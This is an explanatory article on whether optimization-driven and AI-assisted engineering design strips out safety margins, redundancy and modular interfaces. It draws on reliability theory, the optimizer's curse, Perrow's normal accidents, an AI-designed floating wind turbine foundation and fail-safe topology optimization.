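# Whether AI optimization removes the modularity and safety margins that make designs inspectable

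## What makes a design inspectable, and how optimization could change it

A design is inspectable to the extent that someone who did not design it can find out, with reasonable effort, how it works and how it can fail. Most engineered things are checked by such a person. A building inspector reads the drawings, an aviation regulator reviews a new hydraulic system, and a programmer reads a colleague's code before it goes into use. Human engineers usually include features that make this easier, such as spare strength, backup parts, and clear boundaries between parts. Computers now do a growing share of design work, much of it by optimization, in which a program searches for the design that scores best on a stated measure such as weight or speed. The question is whether design by AI removes those features, and whether the resulting designs contain more interactions between parts that nobody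 knows about.

To hold a pump to a wall, an engineer might make a bracket by bolting together an upright, a horizontal arm and a diagonal brace, all standard steel sections. Someone who didn't design the bracket can check it by hand, because each piece has a name and a purpose, a handbook gives its strength, and it is fairly easy to work out what happens if one bolt comes loose.

Now suppose the engineer gives a program the same load and mounting points, and asks for the least metal that can support the load. This method, called topology optimization, computes where in a given space to put material. The result often looks like a tree root, with branches of varying thickness that split and rejoin, and no single branch is "the brace". To find out how much load any branch carries, the inspector has to simulate the whole piece.

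The branching bracket may well be better than the plain one, and it can pass every test that the plain one passes. Those tests are a form of verification, in which engineers compare a design with a written specification by proof, simulation or test. Verification doesn't require anyone to understand how the design works. Inspectability matters most for the failures that the specification left out.

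### What each feature does for an inspector

A safety margin is the amount by which a design's capacity exceeds the demand that its designers expect. It lets an inspector underestimate the load somewhat and still reach the right verdict. For example, with an expected load of 10 kilonewtons and a capacity of 15, a bracket is still safe to approve if the true load is 30 percent higher than expected, at 13. If the bracket can carry only 10.5, the true load can exceed the estimate by at most 5 percent, so the inspector needs better measurements and a finer calculation. Margin also covers conditions that the calculation left out. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the safety of systems in large airplanes, lists margins among its design principles as an allowance for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".

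Slack is spare time, space, material or capacity that lets a system absorb a disturbance before it spreads. It mainly gives people time to diagnose the problem. For example, if a leaking tank takes a day to drain, staff have that long to find the leak.

Redundancy is a second means of doing a job, which takes over if the first fails. It changes what an inspector has to show. Without a backup, someone must argue that a critical part will not fail in service, which is hard to establish for any part. With a backup, it can be enough to show that the design survives the loss of any one part. Under the FAA guidance, manufacturers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and the failure must not be catastrophic. A backup gives no protection if it has already failed without anyone noticing, which the guidance calls a latent failure. The FAA's list includes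 "checkability", the ability to check a component's condition, which helps catch such failures.

Interfaces let an inspector check a design one module at a time. A module is a group of parts with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the design. An interface specifies how modules connect and what each must provide to the others. A design with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that could interact. If the parts are grouped into ten modules of ten, the inspector has 45 pairs of parts to examine in each module and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 pairs in all. This reduction holds only if modules affect each other solely through their interfaces, and heat, vibration and electrical noise readily cross module boundaries that have no physical barrier.

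### Why boundaries make things understandable

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) made the idea of a module precise with a property he called near-decomposability. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j at a rate r_ij per degree of temperature difference. This rate is large within a room, small across a room wall, and zero between cubicles with no common wall. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts can be grouped so that every r_ij between parts in different groups is below some small number ε.

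In the short run, each room therefore settles to its own temperature almost independently of the others. In the long run, the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building. Someone inspecting a nearly decomposable design can likewise replace each module with a short summary of its behavior.

Simon warned that complex systems without this structure may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because tracing all the interactions would exceed our memory and powers of computation. He also noted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, which is a reason for concern when a program searches through all imaginable designs. But their rarity doesn't settle whether a search will find them. Simon found such systems everywhere in nature, and used a parable about two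 watchmakers to explain that complex things can form quickly out of stable pieces.

Human designers can draw boundaries between modules on purpose. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, David Parnas (1972) proposed drawing them in software according to information hiding. Each module should hide one design decision from all the others, and its interface should reveal as little as possible about its inner workings. He compared two designs for a small program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line (by repeatedly moving the first word to the end), and prints them all in alphabetical order.

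Parnas compared two designs for the same program. In one, the modules followed the steps of the processing and passed shared tables from step to step. In the other, each module hid a decision, such as how the program stores lines in memory. Changing the storage method means changing every module in the step-by-step design but only one in the information-hiding design. Parnas also judged the step-by-step design harder to understand, since a reader of its output module must know something about three other modules. He acknowledged that this judgment was subjective, and the program was tiny, so the comparison illustrates his argument well but doesn't measure how much the design matters.

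He also acknowledged that information hiding can make a program slower, because control keeps jumping across module boundaries. He proposed a tool that would merge the modules when it assembled the final program, so the boundaries might disappear from the running code but remain in the version that people read. He noted that his two designs could even be identical once assembled. A design can therefore remain inspectable after the finished product loses its modules, provided somebody keeps the readable version and can trust its translation into the finished product.

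### Perrow's two dimensions and Three Mile Island

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of what happens when these features are missing. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry that condenses his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he sorts systems along two dimensions.

Interactions between the parts of a system can be linear or complex. On an assembly line, where they are linear, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can cause trouble in a part of the plant that seems unrelated to it. Perrow calls a system interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are not visible or quickly understood.

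The other dimension is coupling, which can be loose or tight. Tightly coupled processes have little slack, so a disturbance in one part quickly reaches others. They are often short of time. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US patient-safety site's note on the book, describes processes that must finish within a certain period once started. The two dimensions vary separately. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

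Perrow built the theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open, but the control-room instruments indicated that it had closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The staff judged the level from another tank, the pressurizer. That tank was close to overfilling, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated and partly melted. The radioactive releases were small and had no detectable health effects.

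*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), recounts how a panel light misled the operators. The light showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and they assumed that the valve had shut. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and over a third of the coolant system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes. A backup valve could have stemmed the flow, but this redundancy didn't help because the operators could not tell what had failed.

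Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. He claims that any system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident like this, in which small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread faster than anyone can work out what is going on. He calls such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even though they are rare.

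The American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident* instead names inadequate instruments and emergency training as root causes, both of which a company can fix. Perrow answers that the operators acted as they were trained to, and that the designers had not conceived of the interaction that misled the operators. Both accounts can be right, because better instruments prevent a repeat of the last accident, but designers don't install instruments for interactions they haven't thought of.

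The theory also covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. Perrow says that ordinary component failures cause far more accidents than unforeseen combinations do, and he attributes the Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl disasters to large, avoidable mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies his framework to AI and presents Chernobyl as a case that fits it, which Perrow's own entry contradicts. The label is easy to apply too broadly, so when an optimized design fails, it is worth asking whether the cause was an interaction between parts or a single part that was too weak.

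Perrow wrote about human designers, but his observations about efficiency also apply to optimization. Designers add complex interactions to save resources, as with the waste heat, and tight coupling often gives the most economical operation. He notes that Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The power industry scaled up the American design from small navy reactors to get economies of scale. People traded forgiving designs for efficiency without using an algorithm, so an AI design should be compared with what people would have built under the same pressure. The trade is also not inevitable. Perrow thinks most systems become more linear over time, and he gives the example of the jet engine, which is more linear than the piston engine.

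### What an optimizer does

The user of an optimizer specifies an objective, which is the quantity to maximize or minimize, and constraints, which are limits the design must respect. In symbols, the task is to choose the design variables x that minimize the objective f(x) while keeping every constraint function g_i(x) ≤ 0. The program scores a candidate design, alters it, and keeps changes that improve the score without breaking a limit. It repeats these steps until it finds no further improvement or runs out of time.

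For example, suppose a steel rod must carry 10,000 newtons and the specification allows a stress of 100 newtons per square millimeter, so the rod's cross-section must be at least 100 square millimeters. A human designer picks a rod 12 millimeters in diameter from a catalog. Its area is about 113 square millimeters, which is 13 percent more metal than required, though nobody decided on that margin. An optimizer that minimizes weight and can choose any diameter will return exactly 100 square millimeters. The stress limit is then active, meaning that the stress in the rod equals the limit.

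But if this steel doesn't start to yield until 250 newtons per square millimeter, the specification's limit of 100 already contains a safety factor of 2.5. The optimizer keeps that factor because someone wrote it into a constraint, and removes only the spare strength that came from the catalog. Perrow distinguishes loose from tight coupling in much the same way. Loosely coupled systems have buffers and substitutes that happen to be available, while tightly coupled ones have only those that somebody designed in. An optimizer that removes only the accidental spare capacity therefore pushes a design toward tight coupling.

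This description fits numerical search, which includes topology optimization and other methods that adjust a design's parameters to improve a score. "AI design" also covers language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as compilers and simulators. An agent writes code or specifications much as a person would, having learned from text full of human engineering habits. It may split a program into modules or round up a dimension without being told to, because such documents usually look that way. It may also copy bad habits. The pressure on a numerical search comes directly from the stated objective, while the pressure on an agent comes through its training, its instructions and any tests its work must pass, and is usually looser. An agent can also write an objective and hand it to a numerical search, in which case the resulting design resembles other products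 of numerical search.

### The worry as a chain of four claims

Put together, the case for concern runs like this:

1. Optimization removes whatever is absent from the objective and the constraints.
2. Margins and interfaces are often absent from both.
3. Designs without them are harder to inspect.
4. Hidden interactions therefore increase, a hidden interaction being an effect of one part on another that designers, testers and operators do not know exists.

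Each claim can fail while the others hold.

Optimization removes a feature only if keeping it worsens the design's score. If a clean boundary adds no weight or time, optimization favors neither removing nor creating it. A search may also leave spare capacity in place because it stops early or chooses only from catalog sizes. Language-model agents are the more obvious exception, since they can carry over features that nobody asked for.

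Whether a problem statement omits margins and interfaces depends on the field. Aviation rules specify much of what an inspector wants, including redundancy and the isolation of one system from another. Margins are easier to specify than interfaces because a designer can often express a margin as a single number, like the 2.5 for the rod. No comparable number measures whether a stranger can follow a design, so interfaces are probably omitted more often.

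The claim that removing interfaces makes a design harder to inspect seems well supported, at least when nobody keeps the kind of readable version Parnas had in mind. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of machine translation. Older systems worked in separate stages, and engineers could run sanity checks at each one. A single neural network now does the whole job, without those checkpoints. Removing margins and backups has a more mixed effect. Thinner margins require a more exact analysis, but a design with fewer parts gives the inspector less to look at, and some of Perrow's successors blame backups themselves for adding complexity.

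Finally, a design can be hard to inspect without containing more hidden interactions. The branching bracket is one piece of metal with no bolts to loosen, and the simulation that shaped it calculated how load passes between all its branches at once. Any hidden interactions would come from what the simulation left out, such as a vibration that nobody modeled or a manufacturing flaw. Determining whether it has more of them than the bolted bracket requires evidence other than how hard its shape is to read.

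## How optimization uses up safety margins

An optimizer that minimizes weight or cost almost always finishes with at least one active constraint, meaning a limit that the design meets with no margin. If the design had margin on every limit, the optimizer could remove a little more material, still meet every limit, and get a better score.

An optimized design usually reaches only some of its limits. *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (Sapin, Cousin and colleagues, 2026) describes work with Airbus on two communications satellites that share a rocket. The objective was to maximize the first satellite's working life, which depends on how much propellant it has for holding its position in orbit. The limits covered launch mass, propellant load, and the time each satellite takes to climb to its final orbit. The optimizer reached a life of 20.43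 years, with the first satellite exactly on its limits for propellant and climbing time. The second satellite stayed inside both of its limits, because its lifetime was fixed in advance and using up its margins would not have extended the first satellite's life.

### How often a design on its limit fails

Loads and strengths vary, so a design that exactly meets a limit on average will sometimes miss it. For example, suppose the load on a part averages 100 units, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 15. The part's strength has a standard deviation of 10, because no two pieces of material are identical. Load and strength are independent, and both are normally distributed (bell-shaped). If the only constraint is that average strength must at least equal average load, the cheapest design has an average strength of 100, and the load exceeds the strength half the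 time.

Engineers measure the distance from failure with the reliability index, β:

β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

Here μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the strength, and μ_S and σ_S are those of the load. The numerator is the average margin. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between strength and load, which is √(10² + 15²), or about 18. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

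| Mean strength | Reliability index β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 120 | 1.11 | 13% |
| 150 | 2.77 | 0.3% |

An optimizer that cuts the mean strength by a fifth, from 150 to 120, makes failure almost 50 times as likely. The reliability index also works for designs with many uncertain quantities. *Reliability based-design optimization using the directional bat algorithm* (2018) defines it as the shortest distance to the failure boundary once every uncertain quantity is rescaled to a standard normal variable.

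The satellite results match this calculation. Sapin and colleagues let 18 quantities vary, including thruster efficiency and the accuracy of the propellant gauges, and estimated how often the optimized design would break its limits. The first satellite exceeded its limit on climbing time in 50.45 percent of cases and its propellant limit in 50.30 percent.

### Written and unwritten margin

The design limits for most real structures already include a safety margin, so the structures fail less than half the time. *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018) describes two such margins in US rules for commercial aircraft. Designers must multiply the expected loads by 1.5 and assume a deliberately low material strength, called a basis value, which a stated fraction of the material exceeds at a stated level of confidence.

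Written margin is spare strength that someone has required in a constraint. Unwritten margin is spare strength that a design has for other reasons, such as catalog sizes or a designer's habit of making certain parts thick. As with the steel rod in the previous section, an optimizer can remove only the unwritten margin.

Unwritten margin matters most in conditions that the constraints leave out. Suppose a program makes a car body as light as possible while passing every required crash test. It removes a piece of structure that none of the tests puts under load, since the piece adds weight without affecting any result. A more conservative designer might have kept that piece, and it might have saved lives in a kind of crash that no test reproduces, or prevented cracks that appear only after years of driving. Repeating the same tests wouldn't reveal the loss.

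Human designers can also remove parts that no test requires. Automated design has an advantage once engineers learn of a type of crash missing from the tests, because they can add it to the requirements and have a new design ready for prototyping within days. The safety margin for that crash then becomes an explicit requirement. But somebody has to notice the problem first, possibly because people have died, and the cars already on the road stay as they are. The optimizer will also remove any margin that the longer list of tests still doesn't require.

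An AI system can work to a written safety margin, as a human designer can. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes an AI system that generates computer models of mechanical parts. The system aims for a safety factor between 2.0 and 5.0 with as little material as possible. The lower limit protects the margin, and the upper limit rules out very heavy parts. Because using less material generally lowers the safety factor, a successful search should end near 2.0. Whoever sets the lower limit therefore largely determines the margin, which applies only to the loads in the problem statement.

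### The optimizer's curse

Even a safety margin written into the requirements can be thinner than it looks, because an optimizer usually has only a simulation's estimate of a design's strength, and simulations contain errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone makes imperfect estimates of several options and picks the highest, the chosen option usually turns out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. This happens because the highest estimate tends to be one whose error was favorable.

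Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero and an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

The simulation tends to overestimate the winner's strength by more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose it predicts strength with a standard error of 5 percent, the errors are independent, and all the candidates are equally strong. The largest of 10 such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winner looks about 8 percent too strong. With 1,000 candidates, the largest error averages 3.24 standard deviations, or about 16 percent. A safety margin of 10 percent, twice the standard error, would be enough for nearly any design chosen without looking at its result, but the average error for the winner of 1,000 would use up all of it.

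The same thing can happen when the program looks for the lightest design that passes a strength check. Simulation error affects which designs close to the limit pass, so the lightest designs that pass will include a disproportionate number whose strength the simulation overestimated.

The curse is weaker when some candidates really are better than others. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original figures were 0.22 and 0.00, so the effect fades more slowly than they first reported. Similar designs also tend to have similar simulation errors, and an error that all candidates share can't affect which one wins. The figures of 8 and 16 percent are therefore illustrations, and the real effect depends on how much the errors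 differ between candidates.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate with Bayesian statistics, which pulls it toward the value expected before the simulation. If true strengths vary among candidates as much as the simulation errors do, the correction halves the estimated difference from the average, so a design that simulates as 20 percent stronger than average should be expected to be about 10 percent stronger. The correction requires a decent idea of how large the errors are, which is hardest to get for unusual designs.

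Optimizers often reach such designs, especially when they rely on a surrogate, a fast approximate model trained on the results of a slower simulation. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) used surrogates to choose layer thicknesses and a ceramic for power electronics modules in electric vehicles. Most of the recommended designs had at least one layer within 1 percent of the minimum or maximum thickness allowed, where the surrogate had the least training data. Two optimizers chose designs to minimize stress in the brittle ceramic, and the surrogate predicted about 26 percent less stress in those designs than the full simulation did. Its predictions of how much the module would warp were off by only 0.5 percent on average.

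Yeh then added the checked designs to the training data and searched again, which cut the stress error to about 10 percent. Despite the promising predictions, the lowest stress that the full simulation confirmed was still higher than the lowest among the designs used to build and test the surrogate. A finer calculation changed the full simulation's stress figures by up to 16 percent, so the surrogate may not be responsible for all of the discrepancy.

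Language-model agents run into the same problem when they use a numerical optimizer. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), agents designed aircraft wings for a high ratio of lift to drag. They could estimate the ratio with a surrogate model, which took about a second per wing, or with an airflow simulation, which took about 30 processor-hours. In one run, an agent's first wing had a predicted ratio of 32.76 and a simulated ratio of 32.06. More optimization raised the prediction to 35.70 but the simulated ratio only to 33.15, so a little over a third of the predicted gain appeared in the simulation. The agent then penalized wings that were far from the surrogate's training data, and its next wing reached 33.40. Lift-to-drag ratio isn't a safety margin, but a surrogate that predicts strength could mislead a search in the same way.

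Yang and colleagues also compared numerical optimizers that used the simulation differently. One searched entirely on the surrogate and then sent its 32 best wings to the simulation. At the middle of three lift settings, the simulation produced usable results for only 26 percent of those wings, compared with 77 percent for a version of the same optimizer that used each simulation result to redirect its search. Most failures happened because the software couldn't build a computational grid around the wing or finish the airflow calculation, which doesn't prove that the wing itself was unworkable. But the simulation, which was more accurate than the surrogate, often couldn't assess the wings that the surrogate rated best.

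### Limiting the probability of failure

Reliability-based design optimization deals with variation more directly than a fixed margin does. The user states the largest acceptable probability of failure, ε, and the optimizer solves

minimize C(d), subject to P[g(d, X) ≤ 0] ≤ ε

where C is cost, d is the design, X stands for everything uncertain, and g is the margin left over, such as strength minus load. In the earlier example, an ε of 0.3 percent leads to a mean strength of about 150.

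With probabilistic constraints, the optimizer still pushes to the limit, but the limit is a failure rate. In *A Novel Reliability-based Robust Design Multi-objective Optimization Formulation Applied in Chemical Engineering* (2020), a search with a target reliability index of 3, or 99.86 percent reliability, produced a design exactly at the limit of two of its three probabilistic constraints. The design cost more than one optimized without accounting for uncertainty.

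Sapin and colleagues compared this method with fixed margins on their satellites, setting the margins at one, two and three standard deviations:

| Method | Climbing time over limit | Propellant over limit | Lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 50.45% | 50.30% | 20.43 |
| Margin of 1 standard deviation | 17.70% | 16.39% | 20.08 |
| Margin of 2 standard deviations | 1.46% | 1.89% | 19.74 |
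| Margin of 3 standard deviations | 0.00% | 0.01% | 19.41 |
| Reliability-based optimization | 0.00% | 0.26% | 20.09 |

The three-standard-deviation margin shortened life by about a year, while the reliability-based design shortened it by only four months, hence the claim that the method reduces the performance loss by 66 percent. The comparison slightly favors the reliability-based design because it exceeded its propellant limit more often than the design with the larger margin. Surprisingly, it also lasted as long as the design with a one-standard-deviation margin while failing much less often. Calculating a margin more carefully wouldn't normally help that much, so it would be risky to assume similar gains elsewhere.

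Reliability-based optimization helps inspectors by making the intended failure rate explicit. But the optimizer keeps only the margin justified by the uncertainties it is given, so it removes the surplus that, in a generous fixed margin, would also cover some uncertainties engineers hadn't considered.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed distributions. In the earlier example, a mean strength of 150 gives a failure probability of about 0.3 percent. If the load's standard deviation is really 20 instead of 15, the probability is about 1.3 percent. The assumption of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution matters even more. Someone who knows only the means and standard deviations can guarantee only that the failure probability is no higher than 11.5 percent (by Cantelli's inequality). Guaranteeing 0.3 percent for every possible shape of distribution would take a mean strength of about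 430 instead of 150, which few people would build.

Engineers rarely know the true distributions of material properties and usually estimate them from a limited number of tests. Del Rosario and colleagues simulated this for a hollow cylinder under tension. They chose a true distribution for the material's strength, drew random samples from it, and let the optimizer treat the estimates from each sample as exact. An unacceptable share of the resulting cylinders were less reliable than intended, because the method did not allow for errors in the estimates. Their solution adds just enough margin to reach the target reliability at a chosen level of confidence.

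They also tested the standard aircraft approach, which uses a safety factor of 1.5 and a low assumed strength. It made the cylinder heavier than necessary for 99 percent reliability but did not meet a target of one failure in ten million, so a fixed margin is not always the cautious choice.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions in different ways. Kanno (2021), in *Structural Reliability under Uncertainty in Moments*, requires the design to meet its target for every combination of means and variances within a stated range. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) also accounts for how badly a design fails, since a plain probability constraint counts a tiny overload the same as a total collapse. These methods protect against wrong numbers for the uncertainties engineers have listed. They can't restore the car's missing crash structure, because nobody has assigned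 a probability to a crash that isn't in the model. Del Rosario and colleagues likewise say they don't claim their method suits "unknown unknowns".

### An AI-designed foundation for a floating wind turbine

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, August 2026) describes an unusually complete example of AI design under written safety margins. The AI system designed the floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The China Classification Society, which checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules, granted the design approval in principle.

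The system combines a language model with numerical search. The language model turns the owner's requirements, the sea conditions and the society's rules into a structured specification. A topology optimization program then finds a rough layout for the steel, and another program widens it to suit a 20-megawatt turbine. Particle swarm optimization then adjusts the diameters and wall thicknesses of the steel tubes for up to 100 rounds, moving a population of candidate designs toward the best ones found so far. Detailed simulations of wind, waves and mooring lines check the result. If a program crashes or the design breaks a limit, the language model picks a correction from a predefined set and the system repeats the step. The pressure on safety margins comes from the numerical search, because it sets the steel's thickness while the language model only manages the process.

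The swarm minimizes the weight of steel, subject to constraints that limit how far the platform tilts and keep its natural frequency away from the frequencies of the turning rotor. The utilization ratio, which is the load on a part divided by the load that the rules permit, must not exceed 1.0. Fatigue damage must not exceed 1/DFF, where DFF is the design fatigue factor. With a DFF of 3.0, 25 years of service may use up at most a third of the calculated fatigue life, so that life must be at least 75 years. The optimizer cannot remove this margin because it is written into the constraints.

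Yu and colleagues compared the AI design with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt floating turbine that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The AI design uses 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, against 278 for TuQiang, which saves 8.1 percent, or about 450 tonnes in total. Its estimated cost per kilowatt is also 8.1 percent lower. Its highest utilization ratio stays below 1.0, its fatigue damage stays within the limit, and its platform motions in extreme seas are similar to TuQiang's or smaller.

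They don't report how much margin either design has left. They state that the AI design's highest utilization is below 1.0, but give no figure for it or for TuQiang. The saving could come from a better arrangement of the steel, with every part about as heavily loaded as before, or from loading the steel more heavily. If TuQiang's most heavily loaded part were at 0.80, for example, removing 8 percent of its steel would raise it to about 0.87, which still passes. An inspector would want to know which of these happened, and a table of utilization ratios for both designs would help considerably.

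The 8.1 percent calls for caution for other reasons too. The team submitted only its highest-scoring candidate, so its simulated results may look better than its real performance would, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The main figures come from single simulation runs. Weight may also change during detailed design, which the AI system doesn't do. It produces no weld maps or lifting plans, and it can't organize the wave-tank tests needed to study breaking waves. Two of the paper's authors are TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation, which gave the team good data on the baseline but also a stake in both designs.

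The approval was a real outside check. The society's experts asked for clarification in three rounds, first about stability, strength and fatigue, and then about the mooring system and extreme conditions. The team supplied further analyses and revised the design before it passed. But approval in principle covers only the concept. The society has yet to review the detailed design, the fabrication or the finished structure.

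Yu and colleagues also use the approval to validate their Automated Reviewer, the program that scores each candidate design out of 100 and determines when to stop the search. Steel per megawatt counts for 30 percent of the score and unit cost for 25 percent, while capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life count for 15 percent each. The search stops when a design scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 on every item. The submitted design scored 91, but one approval is weak evidence for the threshold because nobody submitted a low-scoring design to see whether it would be rejected.

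A score that guides a search can't also serve as independent evidence that the search worked. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a system for designing simple structures, where one composite score is both the objective and the measure of success. It partly addresses the problem by checking the results against separate quantities, including the safety factor.

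None of the Automated Reviewer's five items measures redundancy or inspectability. Both appear in an auxiliary rubric that the system uses to filter out poor concepts before the more demanding checks. There, "inspectability" probably means physical access for inspectors, which is narrower than whether an outsider can work out how the design functions. The constraints also require some redundancy, since the rules include accident cases and the team had to show that the platform stays stable when damaged. A backup brace beyond what the constraints require would add steel and cost, lowering the design's score on the two items that count most.

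## How topology optimization removes backup load paths

A load path is the route that force takes through a structure to its supports. If a structure has backup load paths, one member can break and the rest will still carry the load. Topology optimization tends to remove these backups even when the user fixes the amount of material in advance and removing them saves no weight. The standard method assesses each piece of material only by what it contributes while the whole structure is intact.

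### How the method works

The user specifies the space that the part may occupy, the supports, the loads, and a material budget, such as 20 percent of the space. The program then works in rounds:

1. It divides the space into small cells called elements, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them.
2. It calculates how the loads stress and deform every element.
3. It scores each element by how much it helps to resist the loads.
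4. It filters the scores by averaging each one with its neighbors. Without this step, the program often produces checkerboards of solid and empty elements, which seem stiff only because of errors in the calculation.
5. It removes material where the scores are low and adds material where they are high, while keeping to the budget.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the design barely changes.

The usual objective is to minimize compliance, which measures how much the structure gives way under load:

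minimize C(ρ) = fᵀu, subject to K(ρ)u = f and Σ v_e ρ_e ≤ V

Here f lists the forces, u lists the movements they cause, and the stiffness matrix K relates the two. Each element e has a volume v_e and a density ρ_e between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), and V is the material budget. Compliance is force multiplied by movement, so with a single load, halving the compliance halves how far the loaded point moves.

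In the density-based variant, elements can be partly solid during the search, which lets the program improve the design gradually. To discourage partly solid elements in the final design, the program makes each element's stiffness proportional to ρ_e^p, where ρ_e is its density. Zhou and Fleury (2016), in *Fail-safe topology optimization*, give a typical range for p of 2 to 4. With p = 3, a half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of the stiffness.

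Evolutionary variants of topology optimization make each element either solid or practically empty. Yu and colleagues used one for the first layout of their floating wind turbine foundation. It scores elements by strain energy density, the energy stored per unit volume as the material deforms. Each round removes some material from low-stress regions and restores some to empty regions where stress is high. The search stops once compliance changes by less than 0.1 percent.

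### Why backup material looks useless

In the density-based variant, the score in step 3 comes from the derivative of compliance with respect to an element's density:

∂C/∂ρ_e = −p ρ_e^(p−1) u_eᵀk_e u_e

The term u_eᵀk_e u_e depends on how much the loads deform the element, where k_e is the element's stiffness when solid and u_e its movements. Adding material to an element that deforms a lot makes the structure much stiffer, but adding it to one that doesn't deform at all adds no stiffness, so the program puts that material elsewhere. A backup member may deform only after another member breaks, which the standard calculation doesn't simulate.

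Zhou and Fleury show this with three bars that run from separate supports to a single joint. The middle bar is vertical, the outer two slope at 45 degrees on either side of it, and a horizontal force pushes the joint. Because the structure is symmetrical, the joint moves only sideways and the middle bar neither stretches nor shortens, so the optimizer removes it.

They then kept the amount of material the same and asked for the design with the lowest compliance after losing its most important bar. This time the program kept all three bars and made them equally thick.

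| Condition | Compliance, ordinary design | Compliance, fail-safe design |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 47.60 | 64.42 |
| Middle bar lost | has no middle bar | 64.42 |
| One outer bar lost | collapses | 174.00 |

About 26 percent of the metal in the fail-safe design is in the middle bar, which does nothing until an outer bar breaks. The intact structure is therefore 35 percent more flexible than the ordinary design. An engineer who considered only the intact structure would reasonably call the middle bar wasted metal.

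Larger problems show the same tendency. Jansen, Lombaert and colleagues (2014) observe in *Topology optimization of fail-safe structures using a simplified local damage model* that the results often resemble statically determinate structures, which have just enough members to stand up. If any one member fails, all or part of the structure becomes a loose mechanism. But these structures are the easiest to check by hand, because the force in each member can be calculated from the balance of forces alone, without knowing how stiff the members are. Removing backups can therefore make a structure easier to understand, but it also makes a mistake about any one member much more serious.

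Some backup members survive optimization by accident. If the joint in the three-bar example sometimes had to carry a downward force as well, the middle bar would carry some of that load, and the optimizer would probably keep it. Real parts often face many load cases, and a member kept for one may act as a backup in another. Such backups need testing before anyone relies on them, because the optimizer doesn't account for where a failure would require them.

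### What surviving one failure costs

Suppose n equal parallel bars share a load F. If the structure has to survive the loss of any one bar, the remaining n − 1 bars must carry F between them. Each bar therefore needs a capacity of F/(n − 1), and the total capacity must be

F × n/(n − 1)

Without a backup, a total capacity of F is enough. Surviving one failure takes 100 percent more capacity with two bars, 50 percent more with three, and 10 percent more with eleven. Redundancy requires little extra capacity when many members share the load, but an inspector then has more members to check.

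A safety margin can provide some of this redundancy. Zhou and Fleury quote a 1988 aircraft design handbook by Niu, which requires a fail-safe structure to support 80 to 100 percent of the limit load after one member fails. The limit load is the largest load expected in service, and the usual aircraft safety factor requires the intact structure to carry 1.5 times that load. Three equal bars that together carry exactly 1.5 times the limit load can still carry the full limit load after one breaks, so the backup needs no extra metal. This works only if the metal is in three separate bars. The optimizer doesn't favor them over one thick bar with the same total cross-section, because the thick bar is just as stiff and strong.

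This calculation assumes that the load shifts gradually. If a bar snaps while a weight hangs from it, the weight drops and overshoots before it settles. For the remaining bars to survive the overshoot in an elastic structure without damping, the original n bars need a total capacity of F × (n + 1)/(n − 1). This doubles the extra capacity needed, to 100 percent for three bars and 20 percent for eleven. Three bars designed for 1.5 times the limit load might therefore fail one after another.

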